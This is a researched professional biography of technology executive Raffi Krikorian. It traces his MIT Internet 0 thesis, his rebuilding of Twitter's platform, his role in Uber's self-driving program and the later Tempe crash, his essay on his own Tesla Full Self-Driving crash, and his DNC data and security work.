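# Raffi Krikorian: A Professional Biography, from the MIT Media Lab to Mozilla

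## Education at MIT, early projects and Twitter's platform, to 2014

Raffi Krikorian, born in July 1978, is an American engineer and technology executive. He is the chief technology officer (CTO) of Mozilla, the organisation that makes the Firefox browser. For much of his career he has worked in platform engineering, which means building and running the shared servers, storage, software services and interfaces on which a company's products depend. His main posts since 2009:

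- 2009 to August 2014: Twitter, first as an engineer and finally as vice president in charge of the platform
- March 2015 to early 2017: Uber, where he came to lead the Advanced Technologies Center, its self-driving unit
- June 2017 to spring 2019: CTO of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the national governing body of the US Democratic Party
- 2019 to 2025: Emerson Collective, a philanthropic and investment organisation, finally as CTO
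- since September 2025: CTO of Mozilla, a post that Krikorian's own website still listed in November 2026

Krikorian earned a Master of Science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2004 through Media Arts and Sciences, the MIT Media Lab's academic program. His thesis was *Internet 0*. His adviser, Neil Gershenfeld, directed MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms and studied the relationship between physical objects and computation.

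### Internet 0

The thesis dealt with incompatible standards for devices in buildings. By 2004 a builder could connect lights, thermostats and alarms using X10, LonWorks, BACnet, ZigBee, Bluetooth or several other standards, but equipment on different standards could not exchange messages unless someone installed and configured a converter. In Scientific American's *Internet of Things* (2004), Gershenfeld, Krikorian and Danny Cohen, a Sun Microsystems engineer and internet pioneer, compared this with the 1960s, when different computer networks had the same problem. The solution then was a common format for packets, the small addressed chunks in which data travels. They proposed extending that format, the Internet Protocol (IP), all the way down to a light bulb.

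Engineers had assumed that IP was too demanding for such cheap hardware. An ordinary computer splits its networking software into layers, and much of the code only passes messages between them. A bulb needs very little of this software. If the designer writes the needed parts as one small program, it fits in a few kilobytes on a one-dollar chip. The IP information adds about 100 bits to each message.

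Next the bulb needs an address. Manufacturers normally get blocks of hardware addresses from a central registry, which would be unworkable for every light and switch on the planet. An Internet 0 device could instead pick a random 128-bit number, since the chance that two devices pick the same one is about 1 in 10³⁸. To pair a switch with a bulb, the user presses a programming button on the light and then operates the switch. The two devices exchange and store addresses. From then on the switch sends its packet to the bulb without going through a third machine.

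The network was deliberately slow. Each bit is a physical pulse whose length is the speed of the signal divided by the number of bits sent per second. At a billion bits a second, with signals moving at roughly 300 million metres a second, each bit is 30 centimetres long. Pulses that short reflect off every junction in the wiring, and two machines that start sending at once may send many bits before detecting the collision. Networks that fast therefore need special cables, active hubs and skilled installers. At a million bits a second, which is enough for a light bulb, each bit is 300 metres long and fills the wiring of a whole building, so the reflections die away within the bit and the layout of the wires stops mattering.

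Slow bits could also be sent over any medium that could carry a click, because the system encoded data only in the timing of clicks. A click followed by a pause was a 0, a pause followed by a click was a 1, and a pair of clicks marked the start or end of a byte. The same packet could be sent over a power line, by radio or as sound, or printed on paper as a bar code.

Many "smart" home products sold since then depend on the manufacturer's server. A phone or switch sends its command to the server, which relays it to the bulb, and if the company shuts the server down, the product loses some or all of its functions. In the Scientific American design, a server could add useful functions, such as turning off every light at a set hour, but the lights worked without one. Krikorian's much later case for AI that its users control centers on a similar dependence.

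Internet 0 never became a common household standard. Gershenfeld and Cohen (2006) conceded in *End-to-End Modulation for Embedded Networks* that it did not specify how a switch should describe itself to a bulb, was unsuitable for channels that had to run at full capacity, and still relied on the internet's existing servers for messages leaving the building.

Krikorian seems to have been the lead developer on what was a group project. The author note in Scientific American credits him with leading the development of the hardware and software, while MIT News (2004) attributed the approach to Gershenfeld and colleagues. The project grew out of installations by a wider group, including a museum gallery in New York in 1999 and a demonstration building in Barcelona in 2001. Krikorian wrote in the thesis abstract that none of the seven themes was new and that the novelty lay in combining them in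 one system. In their 2006 paper, Gershenfeld and Cohen thanked him as one of nine contributors from MIT.

Krikorian and Jim Youll presented Wherehoo, a location service that software agents could query, in 2000. His book *TiVo Hacks* (2003) is a guide to modifying the TiVo, an early digital video recorder. He taught as an adjunct at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, where he created a class called Every Bit You Make. In 2008, he and the inventor Saul Griffith launched Wattzon, a calculator that estimated a person's total direct and indirect energy use, so that users could compare the energy used by their driving with that used by their eating. *Business Week* picked it as the year's best idea, a distinction also mentioned in *Raffi Krikorian*, a 2013 QCon conference biography.

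### From the API team to vice president

Krikorian joined Twitter in 2009 as an engineer on its API team. An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another, and Twitter's let outside phone apps fetch someone's messages or post new ones. He worked on features for attaching places to tweets and later led the public APIs.

Conference programmes give rough dates for his promotions. In 2012 QCon's *Raffi Krikorian, Twitter Engineering Director* listed him as director of Applications Services, the group responsible for Twitter's core logic. He was a senior director by the time of his talk *Timelines at Scale* later that year, and vice president of platform engineering when he gave InfoQ's *Interview with Raffi Krikorian on Twitter's Infrastructure* in 2013. By then his group had helped to build Twitter into Apple's iOS 5 and to run voting by tweet for the television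 show *The X Factor*.

Krikorian is usually said to have managed 500 people at Twitter until August 2014. That figure appears in New America's *Raffi Krikorian*, a biography from a Washington think tank, and in almost identical words in a biography from the publisher O'Reilly, so the two are hardly independent sources. Paul Writer (2014), retelling a *Fast Company* interview, gave the size of Krikorian's team only as a share, about a third of Twitter's software engineers. That figure also came from a conversation with Krikorian.

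### Why the site failed in 2010

During the World Cup of June and July 2010, Twitter's users often saw the Fail Whale, the cartoon shown when the site was overloaded. The traffic looks small today. Twitter reported 3,051 tweets a second at Spain's winning goal in the final, in archived posts including *Discovering Who To Follow* (2010). Operations slides published by USENIX (2010), an association for computing professionals, give 2,940 for a goal by Japan, when the average was about 1,000.

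Much of Twitter was then a single large program written with Ruby on Rails, an open source toolkit for building websites in the Ruby language. (Anyone may read, change and reuse the code of open source software.) The program produced the web pages, answered API requests and managed the connections to databases and caches. Aniszczyk (2014), one of Krikorian's colleagues, calls it the "Monorail" in the slides *Java\*, at Twitter*.

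Twitter's program struggled under load because of how Ruby handled waiting. Each running copy could handle only one request at a time and sat idle while it waited for a database to answer. To serve more people at once, a machine had to run more copies, each using its own memory. In "New Tweets per second record, and how!", an August 2013 post on Twitter's engineering blog, Krikorian explained that the servers ran out of processor capacity and memory while their network connections were far from full, and that each handled only 200 to 300 requests a second.

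Buying more servers could not solve the storage problem. Twitter stored tweets chronologically, filling one MySQL database before starting the next. Every new tweet therefore went through a single master database, and since people mostly read recent tweets, the same few machines handled much of the reading.

This explains why the site had so little room for a surge, but not all of the downtime. Twitter's engineers described a messier set of causes at the time than the later account does. In a June 2010 post on the company's engineering blog, they blamed three mistakes with the internal network: two heavy components shared one segment, nobody was monitoring it properly, and it was misconfigured. Days later Twitter admitted that its attempts to fix the problems had caused more outages. In July, after the tournament, a long-running query locked the database of user records. Twitter said that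 restarting the database took more than 12 hours and failed to fix the table, so engineers switched to a copy. Francis (2010), in *Twitter under World Cup pressure*, used public reports from Pingdom, a monitoring service, to count nearly five hours of outages and instability by 17 June. The company later put the total for June at more than ten hours.

### Services, storage and monitoring

Twitter's engineers moved the work to the Java virtual machine (JVM), software that runs programs written in Java, Scala and some other languages. A program on the JVM can handle many requests at once, working on one while another waits. The engineers expected more than a tenfold improvement on the same hardware. Krikorian wrote that by August 2013 each machine was handling 10,000 to 20,000 requests a second.

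They also broke the single program into services, beginning with tweets, users and timelines, which they called the "core nouns", and hundreds more followed. Each service belonged to a team, which could change the service's internals as long as other services could still make the same requests of it. A fault in the website would no longer bring down the API.

This created new kinds of failure. Each team at first handled networking in its own way, and when one service slowed down, the programs that depended on it kept retrying and overloaded it with requests. Twitter addressed this with Finagle, a shared library that handled retries, load balancing and connections for every service. It released Finagle as open source, and companies including Apple and SoundCloud adopted it.

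Twitter stored tweets with Gizzard, software that distributed them across many databases according to a hash, a calculation on each tweet's identifier that spreads items evenly. Ten databases can take in roughly ten times as many tweets as one, provided the spread is even. Separate databases cannot number new tweets by simply counting up, so Twitter wrote Snowflake, which generates unique identifiers without a central counter.

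Monitoring mattered more as the number of services grew. Viz graphed the performance of each service, and Zipkin followed a single request from service to service and timed every step. Decider let engineers install new code without activating it, turn it on for a small percentage of users, and turn it off again without reinstalling anything. This was useful because, as Krikorian told InfoQ, software errors by developers were the strongest correlate of failure in any big system.

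Krikorian acknowledged that a change to the format of a tweet could still force other teams to update their services, and he described the new system as more robust but also more complex. Twitter had not fully moved away from Ruby by the time of his 2012 talk, and new tweets still entered through Ruby servers before newer software took over.

### One post, 31 million timelines

A post by a celebrity was the hardest case. The figures here come from detailed notes on that talk, High Scalability's *The Architecture Twitter Uses to Deal with 150M Active Users*.

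Twitter tried assembling each user's home timeline on demand, by searching for recent tweets from everyone that user followed, but the searches were too slow. People were reading timelines about 300,000 times a second and posting only about 6,000 times a second, so it made sense to do the work once, when a tweet was posted. Twitter kept a ready-made timeline in memory for everyone who had logged in within the past 30 days. Each timeline listed up to 800 entries, each containing the tweet's ID, its author's ID and a few bytes of flags. Twitter stored the text separately and retrieved it when someone opened the timeline.

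If Lady Gaga, who then had 31 million followers, posted a message, the system would store it and retrieve the list of her followers from the social graph service, which recorded who followed whom. It would then find each follower's timeline in memory and insert the message's identifier, updating about 4,000 timelines at a time in some 7,750 batches. Twitter also kept three copies of every timeline on different machines in case one broke, so a single message could require up to 93 million insertions. The true number would be lower, because followers who had not logged in for a month had no timeline in memory.

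The median delivery to a million followers took 3.5 seconds, and at that pace this post would take about 108 seconds to reach 31 million. Twitter made around 300,000 deliveries a second in total, so the post amounts to about 103 seconds of the whole system's deliveries. The target was five seconds, and the slowest deliveries took up to five minutes.

Because of the delay, a follower near the front of the queue could read a post and reply while the system was still delivering it to the rest, so people further back could see the reply before the original. The problem was worst when celebrities wrote to each other.

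Twitter decided to stop copying posts from the largest accounts. It would store each of these posts once and merge it into a follower's ready-made list when the follower opened the app. Each reading would then take slightly more computing, but Twitter would avoid the 31 million deliveries. High Scalability put the saving at tens of per cent of computing resources, though according to the notes, work on the merging was still under way.

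### The 2013 record and the second World Cup

On 3 August 2013, during a Japanese television broadcast of the animated film *Castle in the Sky*, Twitter received 143,199 tweets in one second, about 25 times its average of 5,700. Engadget's *Twitter sets new tweets per second record* (2013) gave the previous record as 33,338. The new record was more than 45 times the peaks of around 3,000 that had accompanied the failures of 2010, and Krikorian wrote that users noticed nothing.

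In the same post he reported that Twitter now served the site with 5 to 12 times fewer machines. The gain per machine was much larger, between 33-fold and 100-fold on his figures. Traffic had grown in the meantime, and a request that one Ruby server used to handle alone now passed through several services, so the old and new rates per machine do not measure quite the same work. The reduction in machines is probably the better guide to what the company saved.

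He also wrote that Twitter had "flirted with" 99.99 per cent availability over the previous six months, a level that allows about 26 minutes of downtime in that period. By comparison, the ten hours of downtime in June 2010 meant availability of roughly 98.6 per cent for the month. These are the company's own measurements, and "flirted with" may mean that Twitter fell short of 99.99 per cent.

The 2014 World Cup was an obvious test of Twitter's platform. "I still have PTSD from the last World Cup at Twitter," Krikorian told *Fast Company* beforehand, describing a set of spare servers around the world that would act as "shock absorbers". In June, *Twitter's Infrastructure Team Matures* (Sverdlik, 2014) reported that the team considered the Fail Whale dead. On the day of the final, 13 July 2014, Krikorian posted that the site had had no site-wide incidents during the tournament, whereas in 2010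 every goal and penalty card had caused trouble. His claim did not rule out smaller faults.

### What colleagues had begun or led

Twitter began moving away from Ruby before Krikorian joined the company. MIT Technology Review reported in 2008 that Twitter planned to replace its system component by component and rely less on Rails. Bagwell (2009) noted in *Twitter message queues move to Scala* that by February 2009 the engineer Robey Pointer had rewritten the main message queue in Scala, which runs on the JVM. That April, Venners (2009) interviewed Pointer, Steve Jenson and Alex Payne about the wider change in *Twitter on Scala*, and dated its start to about a year earlier. Search and the social graph service were also running on the JVM before the main rebuilding began.

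Other people led other parts of the work. Marius Eriksen was a core contributor to Finagle, as SoundCloud's engineers noted when they adopted it, and Twitter's Runtime Systems team wrote Viz and Zipkin. Between September 2010 and early 2011, when Krikorian was far from the top of the organisation, the engineering and operations teams moved the entire service to new data centres, which Twitter called the most significant engineering challenge in its history. Twitter's infrastructure engineers later wrote that one of their early network designs had supported the site through both the 2013 record and the 2014 World Cup.

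Webstock's *Raffi Krikorian*, a later conference biography, says he was "directly responsible for reliability and efficiency" and built everything from the storage engines to the software that scheduled work in the data centres. The first claim is fair for his years as vice president, when he ran the teams, answered for the outages and continued with an organisation in which each group owned its service. A rebuilding on this scale can easily stall without someone in that job. Other people did the building, at least by 2013, when he told InfoQ that he no longer wrote software.

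## Uber's self-driving cars and the later crash of his own Tesla

Uber opened its Advanced Technologies Center in Pittsburgh in February 2015, in partnership with Carnegie Mellon University, and hired about 40 of the university's robotics researchers to build a self-driving car. Krikorian joined in March as engineering lead, according to Itel.am, an Armenian news site.

Krikorian was one of the first 50 hires. Aupperlee's *How Uber built self-driving cars in Pittsburgh* quotes him recalling that the workshop then held five Ford Fusions, all in pieces on the floor. Uber had recruited its roboticists first and now wanted people who had built large software products and could release new code quickly, as his teams had done at Twitter.

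### What Krikorian ran

Reporters described his job in several ways. In August 2015, NDTV wrote that he headed the centre. At the 2016 launch, *Uber Debuts Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (Toh, 2016) called him the centre's director, and Popular Science's *Pitt Stop* called him engineering director. Fortune later called him "senior director of engineering".

Aupperlee's more precise list of senior staff, from late 2016, has John Bares as director, Eric Meyhofer as engineering lead, and Krikorian as software director and Pittsburgh site lead. Bares had left Carnegie Robotics, a company he started, to head the centre. In June 2015 Uber also hired Brian McClendon, a former head of Google Maps, to oversee the centre (Fortune, 2015).

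In August 2016 Uber bought Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, put Otto's co-founder Anthony Levandowski in charge of all its self-driving work, known as the Advanced Technologies Group. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* counted Levandowski as the programme's fourth leader in less than two years but did not name the other three.

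Krikorian ran the software work and, by late 2016, the Pittsburgh site. He may have led the whole programme for a time before the Otto purchase, but he did not lead it afterwards. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an essay for The Atlantic, Krikorian (2026) refers to "the two years I ran the division", which overstates his role.

### The Pittsburgh launch

On 14 September 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in four self-driving Ford Fusions. Customers who had opted in might get one when they requested a ride through the usual app. This was supervised self-driving, in which the car steers and brakes while a human must watch and be ready to take over at any moment.

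A spinning scanner on the car's roof swept the street with 64 laser beams to measure the distance to nearby objects. *Uber Unveils Fleet of Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (Wood, 2016) also lists 20 cameras and radar covering all directions. Krikorian explained to Popular Science how the software used this data. Uber's mapping vehicles had driven each street several times, so the software already had a map of the fixed background, and sensors in the wheels measured how far the car had moved. The software had to classify whatever was not background, for example as a bicycle, before it could predict how a cyclist would normally move. The map of the background could also become outdated, since trees grow and lose their leaves.

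Two employees sat in front. The driver could take control at any time, and the car could hand control back to the driver. During a ride of about an hour with Reuters, the staff intervened every few miles. As company rules required, the driver took over to let pedestrians cross, get through a construction zone and turn left across traffic, while an engineer in the passenger seat occasionally adjusted the speed. According to Post & Parcel's *Self-driving Uber cars arrive in Pittsburgh*, Uber acknowledged that the cars needed human help in many conditions, including bad weather. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, told Reuters that large numbers of truly autonomous cars were at least a decade away.

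Aupperlee's claim that Uber was the first company in the United States to offer the public rides in self-driving cars fits the dates, but nuTonomy, a company spun off from MIT, started earlier in Singapore. It began offering free rides to selected members of the public on 25 August, as DW's *World's first self-driving cabs* (2016) reported. It had six cars in a district of 2.5 square miles, and Guinness World Records' *First self-driving taxi service* gives it the title. WNYC's *Uber To Roll Out Self-Driving Cars In Pittsburgh* (2016) had called Uber's fleet the "first-ever self-driving fleet that's available to everyday customers" in August, but this was no longer true when Uber's service started. Both companies put a safety driver and an engineer in each car, so Uber could not claim that its cars were more independent.

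### San Francisco

A few weeks after the Pittsburgh launch, Levandowski set a goal of running cars in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017, according to an internal document seen by Anand. Engineers objected that the goal was too aggressive. On 14 December, Uber instead launched in San Francisco as it had in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each Volvo.

Uber had no state testing permit, although 20 other companies did. California required one for cars capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber argued that this definition did not cover its cars because a person always monitored them, Fortune (2016) reported. A week later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. According to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016), the department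 said it had issued them improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles. It invited Uber to apply for a permit. Uber sent some of the cars to Arizona and returned to San Francisco's roads in March 2017.

One car had run a red light on the first day, and Uber blamed its human driver. In February the New York Times reported that the car had been driving itself. Morris (2017) summarised the evidence in *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*. It came from two employees and internal documents, and suggested that the mapping software was at fault. Uber had therefore used the person in the front seat both to argue that it needed no permit and to explain away a software fault. The reports attribute these statements to the company, not to Krikorian, but his later complaint about Tesla resembles this criticism of Uber.

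### How often people took over

In early March 2017, 43 self-driving Uber cars were driving about 20,000 miles a week, according to leaked documents. The fleet-wide figures here come from Morris (2017), *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, and the figures for two Arizona routes come from Anand.

| | Whole fleet | Scottsdale Road | Arizona State University loop |
|---|---|---|---|
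| Miles per human takeover, for any reason | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Miles per "bad experience", such as hard braking | not given | 2 | 7 |
| Miles per critical takeover | about 200 | not given | none in 449 miles |

A takeover was "critical" if it prevented a likely collision. According to Autoblog (2017), Uber's threshold was harm to a person or more than $5,000 of damage.

Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had reported only 0.2 takeovers per 1,000 miles in California, compared with 1,250 for Uber. That comparison is unfair to Uber because its count could include routine returns of control near the end of a trip, while Waymo's left out many thousands of routine switches. Uber's rate of critical takeovers, about five per 1,000 miles, is a closer match, though the definitions still differ. That rate was about 25 times Waymo's. Many of Uber's miles were also on difficult city streets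 in Pittsburgh. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the US government on automated transport, told Anand that one week of data could not show progress and that the drivers seemed to intervene often out of caution. He also said that Uber would need far better results before removing the drivers.

Krikorian had left shortly before the March figures. At the end of January, when he was still at Uber, drivers were taking over every 0.9 miles, so his departure does not explain the high rate of takeovers.

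Krikorian told staff in February 2017 that he was stepping down to spend time with his family and might return in a different role, according to a Recode report relayed by Itel.am. Recode placed him among a series of top engineers who had left since the Otto purchase. Fortune (2017) listed his departure under 15 March, probably because he did not announce it on Twitter until that month. At least 19 employees left the group between the purchase and late March, according to a separate Fortune (2017) report. Meyhofer replaced Levandowski as the group's head in April.

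### The Tempe collision

Krikorian wrote in his essay that the division had no injuries in its early pilot programmes while he ran it. This is probably right, since news reports of the Pittsburgh and San Francisco launches describe traffic violations and a permit dispute but no injuries. The lack of injuries does not show that the software was safe, because in early February 2017 the fleet was covering only about 5,000 miles a week and employees were taking over roughly once a mile.

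On the night of 18 March 2018, 13 months after he stepped down, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

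- 5.6 seconds before impact, the sensors detected her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.
- At 1.2 seconds it determined that a collision was imminent. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay meant to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to act.
- At about one second the operator looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds she began to steer. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

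Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. The failure was in the process Krikorian had described in 2016, in which the car classifies an object and then predicts its movement, though Uber had had a year to change the software since he left. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

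The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed at Uber were poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

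Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two to one in September and October 2017, despite some employees' safety concerns. The NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. Krikorian's pilot programs had used two people per car, and he had left Uber about seven months before the change began.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and it criticised Uber's safety organisation as it was at the time of the crash. Those criticisms do not establish how good the organisation was in 2016, when Krikorian told Aupperlee that Uber had hired aerospace engineers for their experience with fault-tolerant systems.

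### The crash of his Tesla

In autumn 2025 Krikorian crashed his Tesla Model X on a residential street in the San Francisco Bay Area while it was in Full Self-Driving mode. He had at first used the feature by default only on highways, then tried it on a local road, where it worked well enough that using it became a habit.

Krikorian's Tesla was turning when the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. His hands were already on the wheel, and he turned it to take over. The car hit a wall and was beyond repair. Krikorian had a concussion, but his children, who were with him, were unhurt.

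Krikorian wrote that his memory was hazy, that part of the account came from one of his sons, and that he did not know what the system was doing or why. He added that he did not know enough to say that Tesla's technology had crashed the car. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* reported that the software "appeared to lose its bearings", a stronger claim than Krikorian made in his essay.

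Krikorian mainly argues that people learn to stop watching a machine that almost always works. One that often fails keeps its user alert, and a perfect one needs no supervision. He cited research that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after an automated system returns control. Even at 25 mph, a car travels about 55 to 90 metres in that time.

The driver still takes most of the blame. Full Self-Driving counts as "Level 2" partial automation, so the human must remain in control, and Krikorian's name went on the insurance report. He borrowed the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human user absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Tesla holds detailed records of what the driver did, while some drivers say they have had to sue to get their data. Krikorian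 wanted companies that encourage complacency to share the liability. His example was the Chinese carmaker BYD, which promised in 2025 to pay for damage caused by its self-parking feature. That year a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a death and awarded the plaintiffs $243 million.

Krikorian had sounded different in 2016, when he told Popular Science that he rode to work in a self-driving Uber every day and that it made him "a lot more aware of what's really going on" on the road. When the magazine asked what would happen after an accident, he talked about making sure everyone was safe, investigating, and giving the system more data. He did not discuss liability in the published interview, which the magazine had condensed.

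### How well the argument holds up

One crash of unknown cause cannot show how often Full Self-Driving fails, or whether people using it crash more than other drivers. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment on the essay. Its website warns users not to become complacent, and by its own count the fleet drives millions of miles between serious incidents. That count covers the software and its human supervisors together, so it includes miles on which a driver corrected a mistake. In March 2026, US regulators were investigating more than 80 incidents in an inquiry covering 2.88 million vehicles, according to Electrek. Calculating a crash rate from those incidents would also require the number of miles driven.

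The evidence on attention is much better. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post about the essay, quotes reporting on an early Google trial in which employees commuted in self-driving cars. Cameras recorded some climbing into the back seat while the car was moving. Google then dropped the idea of human takeover and designed a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal. At Uber, infrequent checks of camera recordings between April 2017 and February 2018 still caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules. The operators were paid, had completed at least three weeks of training and had a camera facing them, so ordinary car owners are unlikely to do better.

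The figure of five to eight seconds is less useful for explaining particular crashes. It applies when a car returns control to someone who has mentally disengaged, whereas Krikorian started the takeover himself. He also cited Tempe as a case in which the driver had too little time, without mentioning the television show. The NTSB found that she would have had enough time if she had been watching the road, and that her distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. Its findings support his point about vigilance but not his suggestion that she could not have reacted in time.

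He predicted that the "almost" phase of automation would last for years, maybe decades. Cars, at least, can be designed not to rely on a passenger's attention. When Waymo's robotaxis can't interpret a situation, they stop somewhere safe and contact remote staff for guidance. By spring 2026 they were providing 500,000 paid rides a week, according to the same blog post.

Krikorian extended the argument to chatbots and other AI whose work people must check. He wrote that a user reads the output carefully in the first week and by the third is copying it without reading. His main real example was a New York lawyer whom a court sanctioned in 2023 for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Neither example measures how quickly people stop checking. A reader, unlike a driver, can stop to look up a source, so the delay in re-engaging matters much less. The loss of vigilance could still be serious,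 because an error in a memo may go unnoticed long after someone has sent it. In a comment under the blog post, its author quotes Dan Davies on the equivalent problem for managers, which is how many words of AI output a person can check in a day before their mind wanders. Davies expects every company to convince itself that its own staff can check more.

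## Technology for the Democratic Party and Emerson Collective, 2017 to 2025

In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, and WikiLeaks published them during the presidential campaign. The emails showed a bias against Bernie Sanders, and the committee's chair resigned. The DNC then had nine people working on technology, some of them contractors, according to MPR News' *Here's what keeps the Democratic Party's technology boss awake at night* (2018). The committee ran its own email server. Krikorian told International Business Times in 2017 that keeping everything on the premises was probably the most glaring problem he found, and that at first he was "scared" to log on to the office Wi-Fi.

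Bloomberg reported in a 2018 profile that Krikorian had declined to join Hillary Clinton's campaign while at Uber and regretted it on election night. He called friends who had worked for Barack Obama and considered the American Civil Liberties Union. The DNC announced his appointment on 28 June 2017, four months after he stepped down at Uber. He told Giles (2017), in *The Man with a Plan to Upgrade the Democrats*, that he "felt that the world was broken" and wanted to see whether his experience could help.

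### What a party's technology office does

The voter file, a database of registered voters and the elections they voted in, is the most important thing the office maintains. Campaigns add what they learn from knocking on doors and making calls, and the party buys phone numbers and other commercial data. Campaigns use the file to decide whom to visit, text or show an advertisement.

Democratic staff and volunteers accessed the voter file through VoteBuilder, a website run by the contractor NGP VAN. Thousands of people had logins. The damage from a stolen password depended on whose it was, because a canvasser might see only that day's list of voters, a state data director might see only one state, and a few national officials might see nearly everything.

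The office also supplies campaigns with tools and security advice, but it can't make them follow the advice. State parties are largely independent, and Krikorian called the whole party a "federation". His stated aim at the DNC was to let state parties concentrate on voters, much as he had tried to use solid infrastructure at Twitter to let engineers concentrate on users.

### Stolen passwords and a false alarm

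Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, had his emails stolen through phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering a password on a fake page. Krikorian's team moved the DNC's email to Microsoft and its files to Box and Dropbox. The team required two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity in addition to a password. It also sent fake phishing emails to colleagues and told everyone in the building which teams did worst.

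In January 2018 the DNC hired Bob Lord, who had handled Yahoo's investigation of its huge data breach, as chief security officer. The technology staff grew from 14 when Krikorian arrived to about 25 that autumn and 40 by the time he left. The first and last figures come from a DNC official who spoke to BuzzFeed News for *The Democratic Party's Chief Technology Officer Will Step Down*.

In August 2018 the DNC said it knew of no successful recent intrusion. This is mildly encouraging, but the DNC could have missed some, and Krikorian would not say how many attacks there had been.

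Early on 21 August, the security firm Lookout and DigitalOcean warned Lord about a copy of the VoteBuilder login page that Lookout had spotted on DigitalOcean's servers. Its makers had paid for the servers with gift cards, which hid their identity. DigitalOcean suspended the account, and the DNC contacted federal law enforcement and told reporters it had stopped an attempted hack.

By Thursday the DNC knew that the page was a test. DigiDems, a group that trains digital staff for Democratic campaigns, had built it to check the Michigan party's security, and nobody had told the DNC. Gizmodo quoted DigiDems admitting to a "misstep".

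In *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018), Lord said the episode showed the DNC was now "plugged into the security community". The warning reached the right person, and the phishing page came down quickly. But outside firms had found the page, and DigiDems had not yet sent anyone a link, so the episode could not show whether staff would have given up their passwords.

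The clearest failure was in coordination. Lord said that anyone who runs a phishing test has to warn others who might mistake it for an attack. Krikorian told Bloomberg, "This wouldn't have happened at a technology company." He had no authority over the Michigan party or its contractors.

### Replacing the voter-data system

Krikorian spent more time on the voter file than on any other project. Since 2011 the DNC had kept its data in Vertica, a system it had set up as a temporary solution. WIRED reported, in an article that the DNC (2019) reprinted in part, that the system was known for crashing for 16 hours at a time. A data director in North Carolina told Krikorian that she used to nap in her car until the system came back. Robby Mook, Clinton's campaign manager, defended the system, saying its builders had not expected it to last so long or serve so many people.

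Before the 2018 midterm elections, Krikorian split his staff into two teams. One kept the old system, Vertica, running through Election Day while the other built a replacement on BigQuery, Google's cloud service for analysing very large datasets. This was risky because it took people away from the old system just when campaigns would use it most.

The DNC announced the new Data Warehouse on 2 April 2019. Roll Call (2020) reported that by July 2020 it was the party's main repository, was called Phoenix, and was run by about 60 technologists and data scientists under Krikorian's successor, Nellwyn Thomas. The DNC later reported, from its own measurements, 99.9 per cent uptime, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. Vertica had suffered crashes that lasted 16 hours. Krikorian's successors did much of the work to run and extend the new system, but it is still his best-documented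 achievement at the DNC. He decided to replace Vertica, found the staff to do it, and left behind a system that the party used in the next presidential election.

The DNC had built data systems before. Route Fifty's *Democrats used good data to win midterms* (2007) described a warehouse that sorted 200 million voter records, each with more than 900 fields. Democrats complained that their tools disappeared after each election when the builders moved on, a problem one engineer called "electoral abandonware".

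Krikorian wanted the DNC to maintain a permanent technical base and leave most of the rest to other developers. He said that nobody at the committee should ever code an app, and he hired outside firms to do some of the voter data modelling. The DNC also tried start-ups' products. In Arizona it signed a small contract with Swayable, which tested video advertisements on people recruited online. The DNC then suggested the service to other campaigns. Swayable's chief executive, James Slezak, said the DNC's effort to check the company's claims had been very valuable in a market full of "crazy claims".

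### Who controlled the data

State parties owned the voter data through a cooperative and shared it with the DNC. Allied groups outside the party could not see or add information in real time, so one group might contact a voter whom another had already won over. Republicans had solved this with the Data Trust, an independent company that held voter data for candidates and outside groups. The DNC's chair, Tom Perez, wanted a Democratic equivalent before the 2020 primaries.

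Many state leaders resisted. Ken Martin of Minnesota, who led their association, objected to a plan that he said would put state parties "out of business", HuffPost reported in December 2018. The data was almost the only asset some of these parties had, and a former state operative said it was why presidential candidates came to their dinners. State leaders also argued that the cooperative could add real-time sharing without handing ownership to anyone else.

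Perez attacked Martin and his allies in an email to state leaders, and Martin replied that the states could manage the data without the DNC. Meanwhile, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, planned to put $35 million into his own data operation. A day of talks on 18 December produced a statement about shared values but no plan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018).

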